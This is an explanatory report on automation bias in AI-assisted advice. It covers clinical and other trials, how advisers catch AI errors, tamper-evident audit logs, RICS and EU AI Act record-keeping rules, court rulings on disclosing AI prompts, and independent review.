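Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to two kinds of error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in fields such as aviation act on wrong advice and overlook problems that a system fails to flag. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A surveyor who signs off on an AI tool's valuation of £300,000 for a flat worth £250,000 makes a commission error. If the tool summarises an inspection and leaves out a crack in the rear wall, a surveyor who never looks at the wall makes an omission error.

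Omission errors are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The surveyor can compare a valuation with recent sales, but has to look at the photographs or the building to find the crack that the summary left out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which is about AI systems that leave out safety-critical findings, draws on older research to predict that clinicians will not spot those findings themselves.

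Researchers can count commission errors more easily than omission errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI system, but about 7% of the time, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, in line with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical research.

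### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

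Three assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, contains the scoring plan. Under this plan, doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, a final choice and sensible next steps.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the final diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the remaining three, it lost an average of about 28 points on each case with an error. The loss may have been greater among doctors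 who read the wrong advice, because using ChatGPT was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants used it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who got the same wrong advice from a senior colleague might have made the same mistake. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT.

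To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another group of doctors who received the same wrong recommendations labelled as a colleague's opinion. If doctors followed the errors equally often under either label, the cause would be misinformation in general. Any increase under the AI label would measure automation bias. A further group with no recommendations would show how often doctors miss these diagnoses unaided.

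A misdiagnosed patient suffers the same harm whatever misled the doctor, but the remedy depends on the cause. If any confident false statement misleads doctors, whatever its source, teaching them about ChatGPT's weaknesses will do little, and a hospital would do better to have them form their own view before reading anyone else's.

Doctors also followed bad automated advice before language models existed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell further,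 from 79.7% to 19.8%.

### Warnings and coloured signals

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to make doctors more alert. This time all 72 doctors received recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to give the doctors a realistic idea of how far to trust it in general. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated it by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

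Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. The researchers tested the two cues only together, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show a doctor which of six recommendations to distrust.

The traffic light may work less well in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that language models' own mistakes overlap much more. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green on a wrong diagnosis and might reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked. A trial using errors that ChatGPT had made on its own would be a fairer test.

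Warning people about AI errors has had modest effects. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but checked its mathematics no more than before. Some said they had trusted its mathematical ability from the start, and some blamed the time limit.

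### Do explanations help or mislead?

The FDA's test for decision-support software is based on the idea that an adviser who can see a system's reasons should find its mistakes more easily. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this idea with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

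The members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They then saw an AI prediction for each photograph and could change their answer. The predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and its confidence level, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

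| What people saw with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the system more, whether or not it was right. Because the system was usually right, they gained 7.7 points overall, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the prediction. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would produce a worse average than the prediction alone only for a system that was right less than about 58% of the time. But the average doesn't show who gains and who loses. Someone whose melanoma the system misses is more likely to be harmed if a persuasive explanation accompanies the mistake.

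The doctors had the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph, with no options to choose from. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, although Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

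Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and found that medical students relied on the AI system more than doctors did on the same task. But doctors who would have been right only one time in nine without the predictions could not become much less accurate. The result does not show that doctors would resist wrong advice on a diagnosis they normally get right, and doctors in the Pakistani trial often did not resist it.

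The written explanations also brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis may be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

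On 48 occasions a doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. When the doctor thought none of the passages supported the system's answer, the doctor kept the right answer 23 times out of 25. When the doctor thought at least one did, the doctor kept it only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a passage about the right disease and drug can look like proof even when it doesn't establish the answer.

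In an interview for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender said that some legal research tools cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain.

Explanations worked much better in an experiment using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw only the AI system's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong answers. With a written explanation, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though participants still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers. Explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the reasoning, whereas someone without training cannot easily tell whether a mole's border is "irregular". Similarly, a surveyor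 can check a valuation more easily if the tool lists three comparable sales than if it mentions "strong local demand".

### Should the adviser go first?

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI system's. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were right only where the system was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw its answer first. That share is a crude measure of deference, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions and many would have missed those cases anyway. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

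*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for showing doctors the AI system's analysis before they give their own. In the trial, 70 American doctors used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Overall scores were similar whichever went first, but doctors who saw the AI system's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

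That trial also found a problem with having doctors answer first. When doctors entered their own answers before asking for the system's analysis, the analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the system had gone first. A doctor who enters a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may just get the same diagnosis back, so it is safer to record it where the system cannot read it.

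### Advisers also reject good advice

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the system was wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the system was right, the doctor failed to reach the correct answer at about the same rate, in 61 of 171 cases (36%). Because the system was usually right, the doctors gave more than three times as many wrong answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

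Caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles claim public benefits showed a similar reluctance. Nava, the company that built a chatbot for them, reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. Those without the chatbot's suggestions correctly answered 49% of difficult questions about benefit rules. Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. Caseworkers would have scored at least 96% if they had copied those suggestions.

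A person working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of the 50 doctors could use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional sources, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Doctors made better use of the system in a later trial by Everett and colleagues. They scored 85% or 82% with it, depending on whether they or the system answered first, and 75% without it. The system alone scored 87%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the doctors who used it. Among doctors who answered first, the system's advice improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

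These comparisons make the AI system look better than it is, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. A surveyor who visits the flat may smell damp that isn't recorded in any database.

### Recruiters, bankers and the applicants they judge

Outsiders need protection from unfairness as well as factual error. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, and others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying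 on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They also overruled the fair system in ways that suited their own preferences, so it reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An applicant therefore cannot count on a recruiter to correct a biased ranking, especially if the employer is content with it.

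The European Commission, whose researchers led the study, concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is insufficient. An earlier summary (EU Policy Lab, 2024) emphasised that participants largely ignored the AI advice. The two accounts are compatible, since people who pay little attention to either system will follow both about equally often. But they suggest different remedies. If recruiters defer too much, they need help to resist the system. If they mostly follow their own prejudices, neither that help nor better AI advice will make much difference.

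### What changes outside the laboratory

In these experiments, a wrong answer harmed nobody. Doctors may take more care with real patients, but an older example suggests that they still miss errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

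*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, provides more encouraging evidence. Doctors whose patients had used the chatbot wrote clinical notes that were not detectably different from other doctors' notes, so there was no sign that they had copied its assessments. The comparison cannot show whether these doctors would have caught a serious error.

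Real work is also often more hurried. The Pakistani trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. In the pathology experiment, experts under a time limit were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement, but they relied more on the AI system's estimates and made larger errors when those estimates were misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. A form that lets a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it will therefore discourage corrections.

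A session of about an hour shows little about what happens after months of use. Advisers might learn where a tool tends to fail, or they might stop checking it. The Los Angeles caseworkers also used their chatbot for 14 weeks in their normal jobs, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline. That is some evidence against growing dependence, but it does not show how carefully the remaining users checked the answers.

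Long use of an AI system may also erode the skill needed to check its recommendations. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to an AI system will see fewer cells themselves, and may gradually lose the ability to recognise its mistakes. There is some evidence of this from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In procedures done without the AI system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

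By contrast, Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), a randomised study of about 100 American law students, found that students who had used AI to pull together legal sources later wrote a better legal analysis without it. However, they may have done better because they started the analysis with better notes, and one study session cannot show how years of reliance affect a lawyer. When all the students later used AI to revise their memos, weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse because students accepted harmful changes.

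The largest uncertainty is whether advisers catch the errors of newer systems, which make fewer mistakes. In the experiments, the AI was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trials and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the radiology study. An adviser who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them, and the errors a good system still makes are probably subtle.

Outsiders could still be safer overall. Suppose an old valuation tool is seriously wrong on 10% of flats and surveyors catch 60% of those errors, so 4% of signed valuations are wrong. A new tool is wrong on only 1% of flats, but surveyors catch just 20% of the errors, so 0.8% of signed valuations are wrong. Buyers are one-fifth as likely to receive a bad valuation, even though surveyors have become much worse at checking. A surveyor who signs 100 valuations a year with the new tool will catch about one error every five years,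 and may reasonably wonder whether the checks are worth the time.

A firm that relies on its advisers to catch an AI tool's errors cannot learn much from its own record, because a year without corrections could mean that the tool made no mistakes or that nobody noticed them. Airports deal with a similar problem by occasionally projecting fake images of weapons onto the X-ray screens that security staff watch. A surveying firm could likewise plant a few wrong valuations, count how many its surveyors catch, and remove any they miss before the reports go out. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the tool's own, so the result would probably be an upper limit on the share of real errors the surveyors catch.

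## What should the audit trail record, and who may see it?

Suppose the flat's buyer discovers a year later that the flat was worth £250,000 when the surveyor signed a valuation of £300,000. The surveyor remembers comparing the AI tool's figure with local sales, but the software company has updated the tool twice since. Without a record from the time, nobody can tell whether the tool went wrong, the surveyor typed in the wrong floor area, or the comparison never happened. Both sides need an audit trail that lets someone else reconstruct what the AI system produced, what the adviser checked and who decided.

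### What a reviewer needs

| Record | Example for the flat | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Valuation tool, release 4.2, sales data to 31 May | Whether a known fault affected this valuation |
| Inputs | Address, floor area, length of lease, photographs | Whether the surveyor gave the tool wrong facts |
| Full output | £300,000, with a range and three comparable sales | Whether the report left out a caveat |
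| Warnings | "Few recent sales in this area" | Whether the surveyor had a reason for suspicion |
| Checks | Land Registry search at 14:10 | Whether the check could have changed the figure |
| Changes | None | Whether the final figure came from the tool or the surveyor |
| Reasons | Why a sale downstairs at £245,000 did not matter | Whether a competent surveyor could have agreed |
| Named person | The surveyor who accepted the figure | Who has to explain it |

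Inputs are the hardest item to capture. For a language model, they include the surveyor's question, earlier messages in the conversation, passages the software retrieved from a database, and standing instructions from the developer that the surveyor never sees. The surveyor cannot log those instructions, so the firm needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep them and produce them in a dispute.

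Advisers should make each entry while they work. Even an honest surveyor who writes up their reasons after a complaint may be influenced by knowing what went wrong.

### Making later changes visible

A firm that expects a claim has a motive to alter its log. It cannot do so unnoticed if each entry carries a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

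The computer chains the entries by calculating each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, its hash is *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose entry 57 records the tool's figure and entry 58 records the surveyor's acceptance four minutes later. After the buyer complains, someone adds a Land Registry search to entry 58, which then no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash, entry 59 no longer matches its own, so they would have to replace every later hash in the log as well.

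Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash in seconds, so the firm must put some hashes where its staff cannot change them. Surety, an American time-stamping company, began doing this in 1995 by printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. A surveying firm could print its latest hash on each valuation report. The hash would reveal nothing about the log, but a lender or buyer who kept the report could later prove that the firm had rewritten an earlier entry.

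A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or reveal work that nobody logged. An adviser who consults a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no trace in the firm's log. Financial firms have had the same trouble with messaging apps. Since 2021 American regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff discussed business on apps such as WhatsApp and the firms kept no copies.

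### Why replaying a prompt may not reproduce the output

The audit trail should record the model's output, because running a saved prompt again may not reproduce it. A conventional valuation model with a fixed formula will normally return the same figure if the firm has kept the exact version and data. Language models are less repeatable because they usually choose each word at random from weighted options. If a model gives a mistaken figure of £300,000 one time in ten and £250,000 the rest of the time, a reviewer who runs the prompt once will probably miss the mistake. Even after 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that it has not appeared (0.9^20).

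Developers can set a model to always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences can still change its output. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. When two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version of the model, and a tool that searches the web will find different pages.

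Replays are still useful as experiments, and A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that replays could compare safeguards as well as inputs. For the flat, an expert could run the tool 100 times with the correct floor area and 100 times with the wrong one. The difference between the two averages would show how much the typing error mattered, even if no single run matched the original.

### The records that surveyors must keep

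*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out detailed record-keeping rules. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, has applied them to its members worldwide since 9 March 2026. The rules cover AI outputs with a "material impact" on a surveying service. These can include a summary that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault.

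A surveyor who decides that an AI system will have a material impact must record that decision and the reasons for it. The standard does not require a record of a decision that the impact is immaterial, so a surveyor who wrongly treats an important output as trivial may leave no evidence of having considered the question.

The firm is responsible for most of the other records. Before using a system, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, taking account of the alternatives and the risks of error and bias. It can do this in a standing policy. It must also keep a register of its AI systems, showing each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date.

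A separate risk register has to cover bias, wrong outputs, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what the supplier may do with the firm's data. For each risk, the firm records the likelihood, the probable impact, a plan and a rating such as red, amber or green. Staff who make decisions about the firm's use of AI must update the register at least every quarter.

Before buying a system, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the accuracy and diversity of the training data, any known gaps, and how much liability the supplier accepts. It must record the answers and how far anyone has tested the system in practice. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm can still buy the system but must record the missing information as a risk. If the supplier of the flat's valuation tool would not say how many local sales its data contained, that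 entry would give surveyors a reason to check the tool's figures more carefully.

The most important record for the flat's buyer is the surveyor's written decision about whether the output is reliable. In it, the surveyor must state their assumptions, each main concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and how it affects the output's overall reliability. They must then state whether the output is fit for its purpose. The surveyor might write that the tool had found only two recent sales nearby and that a Land Registry search could fill the gap. After writing that, the surveyor would find it awkward to skip the search, which would have revealed the cheaper flat downstairs.

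A qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise the decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor concludes that the output is unfit for use, the client must receive that conclusion and the reasons in writing.

Firms that automate outputs or produce large numbers of them generally do not need a written decision on each one. They must check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output. The standard does not define a high volume or set a sample size. A firm that values 10,000 flats a year with one tool could argue that this exception applies, and the buyer of a flat might then find no written decision on its valuation.

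The standard also sets no retention period and does not require firms to keep prompts or full outputs, so a firm could comply with it and still have nothing for an expert to rerun.

### What this leaves the buyer

The duties to disclose and offer redress are owed to clients. RICS requires surveyors to tell clients, before work starts, when and why they will use AI, how to contest its use, how to seek redress and whether they can opt out. The firm must also give clients any information it has about its insurance cover for AI use. On request, clients can see an overview of the firm's due diligence and its decisions about reliability.

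In the case of the flat, the client is the lender. The buyer receives none of this, even if the buyer's fee paid for the valuation. The lender could ask for the reliability decision and pass it on, but has little reason to do so while the loan looks safe.

One of the standard's duties may protect outsiders. A firm must get written consent from "affected stakeholders" before uploading private and confidential data to an AI system. The standard does not define that term, but it might include a seller whose home appears in the surveyor's photographs. The seller's consent controls only the data, and does not give the seller or buyer a right to see how the surveyor reached the figure.

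Pullinger and Rowlands point out that judges are likely to take RICS standards into account, so a missing reliability decision could help the buyer prove that the surveyor was careless. But the buyer may not learn that it is missing until the surveyor hands over the file.

RICS could close much of this gap by letting people ask for the reliability decision if the surveyor knows they will rely on the valuation. English law already protects ordinary home buyers in that position, so the change would not create a new class of claimants. It would let some buyers spot a weak valuation before paying for the property.

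### How other record-keeping rules compare

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their working lives. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system works in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

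Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Both periods may need to be longer, depending on the system's purpose. These duties will not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027, and that list does not include valuing a home.

A mistake can take much longer than six months to appear. Mrs Smith's chimney flue fell 18 months after she bought the house. An English claimant normally has six years to sue for negligence over a financial loss, and sometimes longer if the problem was hidden. A firm that deletes its logs at the six-month minimum may no longer have the relevant ones when a claim arrives.

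American securities brokers work under stricter retention rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep business communications for at least three years and some other records for six. Until 2023, brokers had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now choose a system with a time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must let someone recreate the original record.

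| | RICS standard | EU AI Act | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | People's decisions about using AI | Events that the system logs automatically | Brokers' business records and messages |
| Minimum retention | None | Six months | Three or six years, depending on the record |
| Protection against later changes | None specified | None specified in the logging articles | Unalterable storage or a full history of changes |

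Each of the three sets of rules covers something the others omit. A system log might show that the valuation tool returned £300,000 at 14:06, while a surveyor's reliability decision records why the surveyor trusted that figure. A reviewer needs both records, kept for as long as someone can sue and in a form that the firm cannot alter without detection.

### Getting the record through the courts

A buyer who sues the surveyor in England can usually obtain relevant documents through disclosure, the stage at which each side must reveal documents that help or harm its case. A court can also order disclosure before a claim starts if that would be fair and might settle the dispute or save costs. If the software company holds the logs, the buyer can ask the court to order the company to disclose them, even though it is not a party to the claim.

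The surveyor can withhold privileged documents, chiefly confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice and documents made mainly for litigation. A log that the surveyor kept while valuing the flat is neither, because no dispute existed then. Sending it to a solicitor later would not make it privileged.

A recent American case shows how far a duty to produce prompts can reach. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, had sued over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert witness, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, used AI to select documents for review. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that her research assistant ran GPT-4o on the documents, and that CLF told the other side in August 2025 that nobody had saved the experimental prompts.

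In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered CLF to disclose any prompts that Oreskes or her team used to produce her report. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes the order. If CLF finds nothing more after a diligent search, it must say so in a signed response, and the court can impose sanctions if that response is untrue.

According to Mayer Brown (2026), CLF objected that the only precedent the judge cited did not involve an expert. Mayer Brown also noted that the order might cover AI used only for a first sift, whether or not the expert considered its outputs. In November 2026 a district judge upheld the order and added that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions.

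That reasoning also applies to an audit trail. Oreskes described the AI as a "sieve", and an expert cannot weigh a document that the AI has filtered out. The other side needs the prompts to judge whether the AI removed something important, but a court cannot make CLF produce prompts that no longer exist.

### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Bradley Heppner, a former executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read the documents.

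The judge reasoned that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the conversations and disclose them to others. The documents did not qualify for the separate "work product" protection, which in the judge's view exists to shelter lawyers' thinking, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Information that had come from his lawyers lost its protection when he typed it into Claude. The judge left open whether the answer would change if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

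Another federal court reached a different result on work product in *Warner v Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff represented herself. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that the court called AI platforms "tools, not persons" and held that using one did not waive the protection. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging framework on AI prompts privilege and discovery* (2026) explains that the plaintiff had prepared her materials for the litigation and that using an AI tool did not disclose them to her opponent. On this reading, the courts are still asking who made a document, why, and whether it stayed confidential.

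These rulings do not bind English courts, but Litigation Funding (2026), discussing an English tribunal's guidance on AI in *Munir*, lists confidentiality and privilege among the problems of using AI. A surveyor who receives the buyer's complaint is safest calling a solicitor before asking a public chatbot how to defend the claim, because the buyer may otherwise get to read the conversation.

### Other people's secrets in the log

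A complete record of inputs can contain a patient's medical history or a company's unpublished accounts. Courts have begun to restrict what litigants may give to AI systems. In October 2025, the court in *Warner* ordered that nobody should upload confidential documents to any AI platform (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

A restriction on submitting confidential files to an AI system can apply even if nobody uploads them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes *Airbnb v Tillman*, in which a man defending himself in a trademark case gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that the files had stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026 the judge held that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it, and that he had broken a court order by not first certifying the safeguards in writing.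 An adviser who lets an AI agent work in a client's folder should therefore log which files it could open as well as which it used.

Firms can limit the spread of confidential material by recording only a hash of each document in the main log and keeping the document itself in a file that few people can open. A reviewer with permission can hash the document again and check the result against the log to confirm which version the AI system received. A hash alone does not conceal short entries such as valuations, because someone could hash every likely price until one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to the entry before hashing it prevents that.

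### When the record is missing

Losing the record may not help the adviser. Mandagere explains that English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach of duty made the claim harder to prove. In the leading case, *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure the noise to which it exposed a crew member who lost his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that the company should not benefit from the lack of measurements.

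The UKJT's examples include a developer that should have recorded certain inputs and a professional who should have written down a decision about an output's reliability. The latter example closely matches the RICS rule, perhaps because Matthew Lavy, who helped draft the UKJT statement, also sat on the RICS working group.

Suppose the flat's surveyor kept no written decision on whether the tool's output was reliable, and the buyer's expert says that a proper one would have led the surveyor to find the sale downstairs. The surveyor replies that the tool's figure would have passed any check. A court could prefer the expert's account, because the best evidence is missing through the surveyor's failure. The buyer would have a weaker argument about missing prompts, because RICS does not require surveyors to keep them. The buyer would need to show that a competent surveyor would have kept them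 anyway.

This approach helps only with proof. It cannot create a duty of care, so it does not help a job applicant in the same position as the one in *Kapfunde*, even if the doctor's file is empty.

### Do logs encourage box-ticking?

A written reason is easy to fake, so a firm's records can show scrutiny that never took place. If a reliability decision takes ten minutes to write up and a surveyor signs six valuations a day, the paperwork takes an hour, and the surveyor will be tempted to paste in yesterday's wording. A chatbot can write a convincing decision in seconds, including concerns about the data.

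A log may push advisers towards agreeing with the AI system. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed when an AI system had flagged it, and a log would give a future claimant a record of both the flag and the decision to overrule it. If advisers have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the system, agreeing is quicker as well as safer for them.

Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient, and why they agreed with it. Recording reasons for agreement is a good rule, provided that disagreement takes no more effort to record. An adviser who writes down their own view before seeing the AI system's answer also has better evidence that a later disagreement was reasonable.

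None of the experiments on automation bias tested whether compulsory records make advisers more or less careful, so the size of either effect is unknown. The objection is strongest against forms that advisers fill in by hand. Automatic logs of which files someone opened, and for how long, are harder to produce without doing some work. They can show that a doctor signed a refusal without opening the file, though they cannot prove that a doctor who opened it read it.

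## What makes a review of AI-supported advice independent?

A log can show that a surveyor opened the right files, but another person has to check whether the valuation was right. Their review is independent if they did not produce the valuation and their judgement does not depend on it.

A reviewer can examine a single recommendation, the tool that produced it, or the firm's whole system for catching mistakes. For the flat, the corresponding questions are whether £300,000 is right, how often the tool overvalues similar flats, and whether the firm would notice those errors. A reviewer could correct this valuation without discovering that the same fault affects 400 other flats, and a tool with an excellent record can still be wrong about this flat.

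### Reviewing a single recommendation

Auditors get a formal second opinion through an engagement quality review. Under an international standard, ISQM 2, the review must be complete before the firm issues its audit report. Firms need a review for every audit of a listed company and for other audits they consider risky enough.

The firm appoints a reviewer from outside the audit team. In the version of the standard published by Australia's AUASB, the reviewer must be objective and have the competence, time and authority for the job. A partner who used to lead the audit must wait at least two years before reviewing it. ICAEW's *Engagement quality review for smaller practices* explains that the wait is five years for listed and other public-interest companies in the UK, and that a small firm can run out of eligible reviewers.

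The reviewer discusses the most important judgements with the partner in charge and reads the working papers behind them. In an example from Ciferi, these judgements include the value of the company's inventory, the timing of its revenue and the draft audit opinion. A reviewer who is not satisfied raises the problem with the partner and, if they can't resolve it, tells the firm that the review cannot be completed. The partner may not date the audit report until the reviewer has finished.

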